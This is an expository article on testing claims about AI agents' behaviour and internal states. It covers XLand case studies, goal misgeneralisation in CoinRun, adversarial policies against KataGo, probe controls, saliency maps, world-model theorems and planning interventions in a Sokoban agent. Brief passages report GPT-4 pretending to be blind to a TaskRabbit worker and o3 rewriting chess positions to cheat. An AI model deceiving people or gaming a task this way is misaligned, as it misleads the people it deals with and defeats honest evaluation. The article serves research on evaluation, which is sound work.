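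*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions this case, but its main example is the attempt to teach language to apes. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She could have been inventing a name for the swan, or naming the water and then the bird. To judge between these, researchers would need to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, but they had mostly recorded the feats that impressed them.

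The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim could be his interpreter in the jungle. He recorded all of Nim's interactions with the trainers and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's best-known "sentence" has 16 signs and repeats a request for an orange. Terrace asked whether Nim had simply learned that signing rapidly for food or tickling brought a treat sooner. The results, published in 1979, ended the field's funding.

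The XLand agent's throwing raises a similar question about whether it understands what it is doing. An agent that disturbs objects until something useful happens is like a chimpanzee that keeps signing until a treat arrives. In both cases, a short clip of the final success looks like understanding because it leaves out the long stretch of attempts before it.

Summerfield and colleagues apply these lessons to research on whether AI systems "scheme", that is, covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model could not. A description of any agent's behaviour should make clear which steps people supplied.

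They recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, include control conditions, define what they are testing and avoid unwarranted mental language. The last recommendation applies to the XLand paper, which suggests that the agent "understands that it has found a solution" when the slab is in place. The video shows that the agent froze the slab and walked up it, but the episode does not test whether the agent understood that it had found a solution.

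The comparison with apes has its limits. AI improves quickly, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that a study with every possible control may appear too late to be useful. But researchers with a simulator can put an identical copy of the agent back in the same situation 100 times, often within an hour, which the Gardners could never do with an ape. They therefore have less excuse for not reporting how often the behaviour occurred.

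### Claims that need only one example

One clear case can establish that a behaviour is possible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour and uses them to argue that reward-driven training can create new knowledge. Its examples include Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that went against centuries of accepted wisdom and gave people new strategies to study. Experts can judge the move from the record of the game, without guessing at what went on inside the program. Move 37 does not show how often reward-driven agents make such discoveries, but the argument requires only that they can.

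One episode can also refute a general claim. If a developer says a robot never drives off a loading dock, a single fall proves the developer wrong. This matters most for rare events, which ordinary testing tends to miss. If a robot falls once in 10,000 trips, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall. A company that has recorded a fall should investigate it without waiting for a reliable estimate of the rate.

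Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes are useful for drawing attention to worst cases, but insist that researchers then check whether the behaviour recurs. They compare it to a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. The player may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a longer record of calls can show which. Similarly, one fall proves that the robot can fall, but the company has to reproduce the fall to find out whether the cause was a wet floor, a faulty sensor or something the robot learned in training.

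Case studies are also a good source of hypotheses. For example, watching the XLand agent led to the idea that it disturbs objects when it is stuck, which a table of returns would not have suggested.

### Turning the ramp episode into a test

An evaluator can start by writing down the rival explanations and what each one predicts:

| Explanation of the throwing | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The agent is trying to build a ramp | It throws slabs more than spheres, and mostly towards the upper floor |
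| It is looking for a hidden ramp | It moves objects big enough to hide a ramp and leaves small ones alone |
| It disturbs objects whenever it is stuck | It throws objects of any shape and size, in any direction |

The next step is to change one feature of the world and keep the rest the same. Replacing the slab with a sphere makes a ramp impossible, so an agent that was trying to build one should throw less often. Suppose the agent throws an object towards the upper floor in 40 of 100 runs with the slab. If it does so in 38 of 100 runs with the sphere, it is probably not aiming to build a ramp. If it does so in only 5, it is much more likely that it was trying to build one.

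A separate test can check whether the agent freezes the slab because it could serve as a ramp. In half the runs, the slab starts out leaning against the upper floor, and in the other half it lies flat on the ground. If the agent freezes it equally often in both positions, the freezing is not a response to a possible ramp.

The evaluator should decide how to score the runs before watching any of them. Otherwise, they may count a throw as aimed at the upper floor because it happened to land there. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of language models playing chess on these grounds. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games, which is plainly cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Such moves may simply be bad ones. The evaluator should also report every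 run, including those in which the agent did nothing interesting.

The other two XLand episodes need equally small changes. In the first, the evaluator could remove the yellow sphere from the goal. An agent that still carries the pyramid to the sphere is attracted to spheres rather than choosing between options. In the puzzle, the evaluator could change the goal so that the black cube belongs in the middle. If the agent still stops when purple is in the middle, it is making that row out of habit rather than checking its goal.

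Counting how often a behaviour occurs does not by itself rule out rival explanations for it, as another XLand experiment shows. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the agent during training and paired each with every version, including itself, for 1,000 episodes per pairing. One player could put either a purple or a yellow sphere, both equally far away, on its target floor, while the other needed the yellow sphere for a different floor. When paired with copies of themselves, later versions left the yellow sphere alone more often, which the team interprets as avoiding conflict.

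The counts make the trend convincing. But purple was always the peaceful choice, and the whole experiment took place in one world. An agent that had come to prefer purple spheres, or the side of the world where they were placed, would produce the same trend. AdA's apparent preference for black cubes or left-hand paths shows that agents do pick up such habits. Swapping the colours and positions of the spheres in half the episodes would distinguish between these explanations.

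### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) report a complete investigation of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, in which the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This happened with several training seeds, so the result was not specific to one agent.

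Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for. During training, "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" all earned the same reward. An agent that fell into the first pit would instead show a failure of capability.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the team worked out how often a policy would miss an invisible coin. Agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

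Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, show how misleading the result can be without a baseline. They repeated the experiment with their own agent and tested it on 50,000 altered levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent. Given only the first figure, a reader might think the agent was looking for coins at least some of the time.

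With so many levels, the standard error of the 3.63-point difference is only about 0.3 points, so the difference is not due to chance. But it does not show that the agent was seeking coins. The agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it got further through the levels and passed more coins on the way. Armstrong and colleagues checked this explanation by watching the agent play. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it, which helped to explain the difference in scores.

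Langosco and colleagues then separated "go right" from "go to the wall" by letting agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it carried on to the right. By the formula above, this means a true rate of at least 97 per cent. However, the network's internal prediction of reward was highest just before the wall, which suggested a different goal from the agent's behaviour.

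If ambiguous training caused the problem, less ambiguous training should reduce it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often in the altered levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the experiment and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. The amount of variation needed depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained to find cheese in the top right-hand corner kept heading for that corner until the area in which the cheese was placed during training became quite large.

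The failure took another form in a game where agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues gave them twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

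Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to calculate whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or is merely lost. For a path τ, they compare two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ), the probability that an agent seeking some goal would take this path, averaged over possible goals;
- p_dev(τ), the probability that a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it would produce this path, averaged over possible rules.

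The method compares how well a goal and an alternative description explain an agent's path. On a 20-by-20 grid, it gave a 99.99 per cent probability that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-seeking agent. For a path that mostly wandered at random, it gave about 7 per cent. This was an easy test because the team had generated the paths to fit each description. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

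### Unusual opponents in Go

An evaluator might think of moving a coin without help, but other weaknesses may be found only by training a second program to look for them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against fixed copies of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponents therefore learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes rather than to play well. They won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet lost to human amateurs. Human experts could also learn the strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

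The researchers claimed that KataGo had a serious weakness, so deliberately selecting opponents that won does not undermine their result. They also counted wins. For example, one opponent won 1,007 of 1,052 games against a version of KataGo that the researchers had modified to resist an earlier opponent.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether defences could remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an opponent learned to attack and KataGo learned to defend. The final program beat all the earlier opponents most of the time. Then they trained new opponents:

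| Defence | Positions KataGo searched per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Each row involves a different opponent, so the table does not isolate the effect of deeper search. A Go program built on another type of neural network was vulnerable too. *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go* reports that the defences increased the computing power needed to find successful attacks, compared with the undefended KataGo. A comment on the same post suggests that the weakness persists because KataGo learns by playing against itself, and the positions that most of the attacks exploit rarely come up in those games.

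A developer who claims to have fixed a weakness like this should therefore test the repaired agent against opponents trained after the repair, because beating the old opponent shows only that the agent has learned to handle that opponent.

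## Reading what an agent represents

In the cube puzzle, the XLand agent may have stopped because it detected its success or out of habit. An evaluator can look for evidence in the network's internal activity, the numbers its units output at each step, as well as in the agent's behaviour. If this activity reliably differs between moments of success and other moments, it contains information about success.

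### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the situation from an agent's internal activity. Suppose the corridor robot's memory consists of 256 numbers, and we want to know whether they record the charger's side. We run the robot in many corridors and save the 256 numbers at each step, along with the correct label, "left" or "right", from the simulator. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "left" if the total is above zero. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the robot's. We then test the probe on corridors it was not trained on.

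Plain accuracy is misleading when a property is rare. If an agent is earning reward in 100 of 1,000 recorded moments, a probe that always answers "no reward" is right 90 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy gives rewarded and unrewarded moments equal weight:

BAC = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].

TP and FN count the rewarded moments that the probe labels correctly and incorrectly, and TN and FP count the same for unrewarded moments. A probe that always outputs "no reward" has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0 + 1), or 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A probe that correctly labels 80 of the 100 rewarded moments and 810 of the 900 others has a lower plain accuracy, 89 per cent compared with 90, but a balanced accuracy of 85 per cent.

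### XLand's map of activity

Stooke and colleagues recorded activity from three parts of the XLand agent's network: its memory, the part that encodes the goal, and the part that combines the two before the agent chooses an action. They report using 30,000 episodes in the paper's main text but 3,000 in the appendix, with 60 moments from each, or 180,000 moments in all.

They then fitted a self-organising map to the recordings from each part. The map has 900 nodes arranged in a disc, and each node holds a pattern of activity. For every recorded pattern, the software finds the node with the most similar pattern, then shifts that node's pattern and those of its neighbours slightly towards the recorded one. Similar moments end up on nearby nodes. Unlike an ordinary probe, the map is fitted without labels, so it has less opportunity to learn the answer by itself.

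The team used the labels only after this step, to calculate the share of each node's moments that had a given property, such as earning reward. If that share was above a threshold, every moment on the node counted as having the property. The team chose the threshold that gave the highest balanced accuracy, and said the activity represented the property if that accuracy was at least 0.8.

That cut-off is a convention, and a classifier for a rare property can pass it while raising many false alarms. A classifier that correctly labels 80 per cent of the 100 rewarded moments and 80 per cent of the 900 others will flag 80 rewarded moments and 180 unrewarded ones, so only 31 per cent of the moments it flags are rewarded.

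The network's activity showed whether the agent was in a rewarding state. Reward was not among the agent's inputs, so it must have worked this out from the images and its goal. But two training objectives besides maximising reward pushed the network towards this result. The network had to predict which relations in its goal were currently true, and its estimate of future reward had to match that of a second estimator, which received the latest reward as an input. The finding is therefore poor evidence that reward alone teaches an agent to recognise success.

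The activity also revealed whether the agent was holding an object, but this is unremarkable because the agent receives that fact as an input.

Stooke and colleagues report that they could not decode the state of all the relations in the goal, including those in options the agent was not pursuing, from the agent's activity. They conclude that the agent mainly attends to what matters for its current option. However, the appendix defines the property they tested as true when all the agent's predictions about the relations in its goal are correct. Suppose the agent gets them all right 95 per cent of the time and errs at unpredictable moments. Its activity then contains nearly the whole state of the goal, but no classifier could tell when the agent was wrong, so balanced accuracy would be about 50 per cent. A direct test would be to train a separate probe for each relation in the options the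 agent was ignoring.

### Value graphs and a "content" agent

The three XLand case studies include graphs of the agent's value estimates, which are its network's predictions of future reward. The network makes one prediction for the whole goal and one for each option. The agent's discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away (about 13 seconds) counts 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

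In the first episode, the estimate for taking the pyramid to the yellow sphere jumped when the sphere came into view, and the agent then changed course. The network uses these estimates to decide how much weight each option gets, so they influence the agent's actions. That makes the graph better evidence than a reading from an unconnected part of the network, though the agent might have turned towards the sphere even without the jump.

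The agent's estimates are not always coherent. A goal with several options should never be worth less than its best option, since the agent can always choose that one. The estimates satisfied this rule only about 90 per cent of the time, even though training had penalised violations.

In the ramp episode, the estimate rose rapidly when the agent saw the purple pyramid ahead with the frozen slab leading up to it. Stooke and colleagues also noticed that the map of activity looked much like it had at the end of the first episode, a pattern they describe as the sign of a "content" state. They measured a high prediction of reward and a familiar pattern of activity, not satisfaction, so "predicts high reward" would describe the result without suggesting a feeling.

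Even the plainer description does not explain why the prediction rose. It might rise whenever the pyramid is close and in the middle of the view, whether or not the agent can reach it. An evaluator could test this by showing the agent the same scene with a slab that is too short to climb. If the prediction rises just as much, it does not depend on there being a way up.

The cube puzzle fits less well with the idea that the agent knew it had won. The paper describes the agent as "clearly not content" after it reached the winning arrangement, judging by its internal state and value estimate. So the value graph did not confirm that the agent recognized its success, even though this was the episode where stopping looked most like recognition. The map shows that rewarding states are usually readable across many episodes, but this one may not have been.

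### Information that the agent does not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the corridor robot gets a camera, and the walls are red in some corridors and blue in others. Its memory may store the colour along with the rest of the image, and a probe could read it with perfect accuracy. But if the robot moves exactly the same way in both, the colour doesn't affect its choices.

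A powerful enough probe can also learn to compute the information itself, even if the agent does not. If the agent's activity were a copy of the camera image, a large network trained on it could learn to recognise chargers, and its success would show only that chargers are visible in the image. Restricting the probe to a simple formula, such as a linear one, reduces this risk. But an agent may store information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, so a failed probe does not show that the information is missing.

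### Controls for a probe

The simplest control is an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. The evaluator feeds it the same images and trains a new probe on its activity. Random weights scramble an image without necessarily destroying the information in it, so this probe may still do well. If it reads reward with a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent and the probe on the trained agent reaches 82 per cent, training added little that the probe could detect. The XLand analysis does not include this comparison.

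Arbitrary labels test how much a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), the subject was ELMo, a language model, and the probes had to label each word's part of speech. As a control, every distinct word received a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar could help with these labels, so a probe had to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

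| Probe | Parts of speech | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's high score on the real task is little evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn nonsense almost as well. Shrinking the network to ten hidden units made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy.

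Measuring selectivity also changed a comparison between two layers of ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 per cent, against 96.6 on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4 points, against 26.0 on the first). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

For an agent, the equivalent of a repeated word might be a world or a moment in the episode. Reward tends to come late in an XLand episode, after the agent has found the right objects, and the agent's internal activity reveals whether the episode is in its first half. A probe for reward could therefore score partly by detecting how far the episode has progressed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where the property of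 interest was more common early in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that position is the only useful information a probe can learn from them. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their shuffled counterparts. In XLand, an evaluator could shuffle the reward labels among different episodes at the same time step.

Low selectivity does not prove that the property is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says it leaves us unable to tell whether the probe relied on relevant structure or on something spurious. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that the paper's other tests had found highly selective scored 74.48 per cent on arbitrary labels. The paper objects that the control assumes success on such labels comes entirely from the probe. If the activity makes each word easy to identify, part of that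 success comes from the activity.

An evaluator can also check a probe by comparing it with a classifier trained on a few simple facts, such as the time step, the last action and the length of the goal. For example, Stooke and colleagues report that the goal-encoding part of the network distinguishes between situations one relation away from reward and those further away. If every option in a goal has only one relation, the agent can never be more than one relation away, so the length of the goal might explain much of this result.

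Finally, the probe needs a test in new situations. Two moments half a second apart look almost the same, so a random split of moments puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. Each episode, and preferably each world, should be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. A stricter test for XLand would train the reward probe on goals about spheres and test it on goals about cubes. If the probe still works, it is probably detecting something closer to success in general than to a particular arrangement of spheres.

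### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. To make one, researchers may blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the agent's preferences among its actions change, then repeat this for every patch. Other methods hide a whole object or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Because the map looks like a picture of what the agent is paying attention to, people can easily infer a strategy that the map doesn't show.

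Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers were using these maps. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 of the 90 papers they surveyed. In 40 of the claims, researchers tried to explain the behaviour, not just describe what the map highlighted. They backed only three claims with further experiments. Some claims could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

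Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations in adjustable copies of two Atari games. They changed the game's state, for example by moving bricks or enemies, because blurring pixels can produce images the game would never show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap through the bricks, or tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. A popular explanation holds that agents learn to aim at tunnels, and a saliency map did highlight one, but partly because of where it was on the screen. When researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened if the tunnel moved left and strengthened if it moved right. The pattern also changed when they reflected the whole scene, including the ball and paddle.

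The experiment measured salience, not where the ball went, so it does not prove that the agent never aims at tunnels. A direct test would count how often the ball enters tunnels in different places.

In Amidar, the game that Witty and colleagues also modified, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to track its position on a familiar route. The team froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Total reward changed in every case, and resetting or randomising the score clearly made the agent play worse. But the saliency stayed close to the original pattern, and changes in saliency were only weakly related to changes in reward, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.27. The saliency map correctly indicated that the score affected the agent's behaviour, but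 it could not show how much or in what way.

The last test checked the team's impression, from watching Amidar, that enemies became more salient as they approached, as if the agent were tracking nearby threats. Measurements over 1,000 frames cast doubt on this, showing at most a weak relationship. When the team moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations for all five were between −0.07 and 0.04.

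The tests cover two games and one training method, so they cannot show how often explanations from saliency maps are wrong. They do support Atrey and colleagues' recommendation to use the maps to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by changing the game.

### Must a general agent contain a model of its world?

A probe that reads the charger's position gives information about the present. To plan, an agent also needs to predict what its actions will do. Researchers call the source of such predictions a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and also covers video generators and learned simulators. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model narrowly as a set of estimates, within a stated error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to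 each possible next state. They prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of long goals must contain such a model.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It accepts goals made of steps in order, such as "reach the charger, then the bare end, then the charger again", and goals that offer a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

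Let P be the true probability of some result and P̂ the estimate derived from the agent's behaviour. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and a move to the right works 80 per cent of the time. With δ = 0.1, an agent that handles goals of depth 11 must yield an estimate of that probability within 0.19 of the true value. At depth 101, the estimate must be within 0.06.

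The bound is weak for rare events. If a move has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a fall, the error at depth 101 can be almost 0.005, nearly five times that probability, so an agent could meet the theorem's standard without representing this risk at all.

### Extracting the model from behaviour

The proof shows how to recover the model without looking inside the agent. The evaluator offers the robot a choice between two goals. Both require it to try moving right from a certain square ten times, returning to that square after each attempt. The robot achieves one goal if the move works at most r times, and the other if it works more than r times. The two goals also require different first actions, so the robot's first action reveals which goal it has chosen.

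If the true probability is 0.8, the chance of more than seven successes is 68 per cent, so a perfect agent bets on "more than seven" when r = 7. The chance of more than eight is only 38 per cent, so the agent switches to "at most eight" when r = 8. An evaluator who sees a perfect agent switch at r = 8 can infer that the true probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for other moves recovers the rest of the model.

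Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also prove that agents whose goals involve only the next state don't need such a model. To choose correctly, the robot only needs to know that "right" is more likely than "left" to put it on the charger, not whether the chances are 90 and 10 per cent or 51 and 49.

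### How much the theorem establishes

"Contain" has a weak meaning here. The imaginary table that lists the right action for every situation and task would count as containing a model, since an evaluator could recover all the probabilities from the actions it lists, even though the table never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues likewise say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

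The goals in the proof are also close to direct questions about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state, provided δ is below one half. In this version, the agent has to make one informed choice at the start about which event is more likely, and can then wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It may achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and might fail if slow success counts for less. The second limitation matters because most practical tasks penalise delay.

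Another difficulty is that real agents handle some goals better than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone must fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. Their result is consistent with the original theorem, which concerns only goals up to a stated depth.

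They demonstrated this in a maze with 625 states. The agent found near-optimal routes to a key and a door at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when the targets were a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agents in these experiments planned with an explicit model built from their experience, so the results show that the method can locate the reliable parts of a known model, not that agents without an explicit model have a hidden one. Certification also requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, which an evaluator may have for a simulator but rarely has for a warehouse.

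### When no model turns up

If a probe finds no world model in an agent that meets the theorem's conditions, the probe has missed it. The model may have a form that the probe cannot detect. It may also be spread across the agent's responses to many goals, so that no single episode's activity contains all of it.

A failure of the behavioural method is more informative, because the theorem guarantees that the method works on any agent that meets the theorem's conditions. If the recovered probabilities are further from the truth than the bound allows, the agent is not general in the theorem's sense. The agent could still have an accurate model but plan badly with it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might find knowledge in such an agent that its behaviour does not reveal.

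For many agents, the theorem does not imply that a world model is present or absent. XLand's goals describe what must be true at a single moment and cannot specify an order of steps, so an evaluator could not give the 2021 agent the goals that the method needs. At depth 1, the bound places no limit on the error. The agent's high scores therefore do not prove that it has a world model, and would be consistent with finding none. If a probe did find one, the evaluator would still have to alter that model and watch the agent's behaviour to learn whether the agent plans with it.

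## Changing internal states to test what they do

Suppose a probe can read the charger's side from the corridor robot's memory. An evaluator can test whether the robot acts on that information by altering it. The probe's weights give a direction in which to change the memory's 256 numbers so that the probe's reading flips from "right" to "left". If the robot uses the same information to choose which way to go, it should now walk left even though the charger is on the right. The evaluator writes down this prediction, makes the change in 100 runs and counts how often the robot goes left.

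Any large disturbance might also send the robot the wrong way, so the evaluator needs a control, usually a random change of equal size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the robot walks left in 90 runs after the intended change and in 10 after random ones, the direction of the change matters. If it walks left in 45 runs after each kind of change, both probably just disrupted the memory. A run in which the robot freezes doesn't count as a success, even though its behaviour changed, because the evaluator predicted a walk to the left.

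Comparing a chosen change with many random ones is more reliable than comparing it with just one, which could be unusual. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), which altered language models' decisions about using tools, compared its chosen directions with 59 random ones of equal size. The chosen direction beat them all in every setting. A direction no better than random would rank first out of 60 only 1.7 per cent of the time. In a test on one model, the chosen direction gave a net gain of 55, but random and reversed directions gave 14, so some of the gain could have come simply from disturbing the model.

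### How plans form in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses interventions to test whether an agent plans. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent's network has three layers, each with its own memory, and runs through them three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. The agent trained on reward for 250 million steps and had no built-in component for simulating the game. It solved 97.3 per cent of new levels, and it solved more of the harder levels when the team made it stand still for a few steps first. That looks like planning, but a large stock of learned habits might produce the same results.

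Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They looked for two concepts that such plans might use, each defined for every square of the board. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either concept takes the value "never" if the agent won't make that move.

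Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square. Linear probes that read only a square's 32 numbers predicted both concepts far better than probes that read the square's contents. The memory therefore contained information about the future that was not visible in the square.

Drawn as arrows, the predictions map the agent's apparent plan. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with some mistakes. Over successive ticks, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, they showed it taking a longer route that avoided the problem.

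When the team made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows matched its later moves better. That alone could mean the network was settling on a choice, good or bad. A further experiment links the extra ticks more closely to search. It used levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at its far end. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time, but when it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three extra steps to do so. We would expect this if a route grows backward from the far end and must reach the entrance before the agent moves.

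The benefit of extra time is an imperfect sign of planning, though, because an agent that has learned to plan quickly may gain little from waiting. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the benefit appeared within 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

### Steering the agent onto a worse route

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. In another 200, it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent chose the short way. The team then changed the 32 numbers g at selected squares:

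g′ = g + w,

where w is the probe's weights for the value they wanted to write in. They added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent had made that first move. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The random vectors had a similar size to the probes' vectors:

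| Route changed | Layer | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the squares on the short route can be enough to make the agent take the only other route. Their results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors for the agent's path, so the baseline is uncertain. The evidence is strong for the agent's path and for the box's route in layer 3, but much weaker for the box's route in layer 1. Each set of 200 levels also contains only 25 designs, each in eight orientations.

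The team wrote in only the first direction of the long route, but in the examples it shows, the other arrows changed to form the rest of that route. This suggests that the intervention changed a plan rather than just forcing one move.

The team also tried to improve the agent's play on 200 levels with a blockable corridor, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. Editing the agent's internal state to represent a step into the corridor, or a push that moved the box out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Damage to the network is unlikely to explain this improvement.

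These experiments are stronger evidence of planning than any number of solved puzzles. An agent that relied on good habits could also solve the puzzles, but we would have no reason to expect altering its prediction about a distant square to redirect it. The interventions also add to the evidence from the probes, which could have detected information that the agent never used.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less complete. It comes largely from selected examples in which the agent replaces a bad route with a better one, and these have the same weaknesses as any case study. The interventions mainly test whether the agent acts on its plans.

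The result also comes from a favourable case, because Sokoban takes place on a grid, each move affects only nearby squares, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in two differently proportioned versions of the network and in a more standard design without a memory, but they had to make the vectors four times as large for two of these three networks.

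The results were weaker in Mini PacMan, a game where the agent eats food and avoids ghosts. The team found little sign of the path concept they had detected in the Sokoban agent. After trying other concepts, they could predict which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps, but they report only probing results for this game. They leave open whether a standard agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment, so an agent such as XLand's would need its own test.

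### From a readable plan to a mechanism

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another network with the same three-layer design, trained on ten-by-ten boards. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The team inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 carried parts of a route. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed right.

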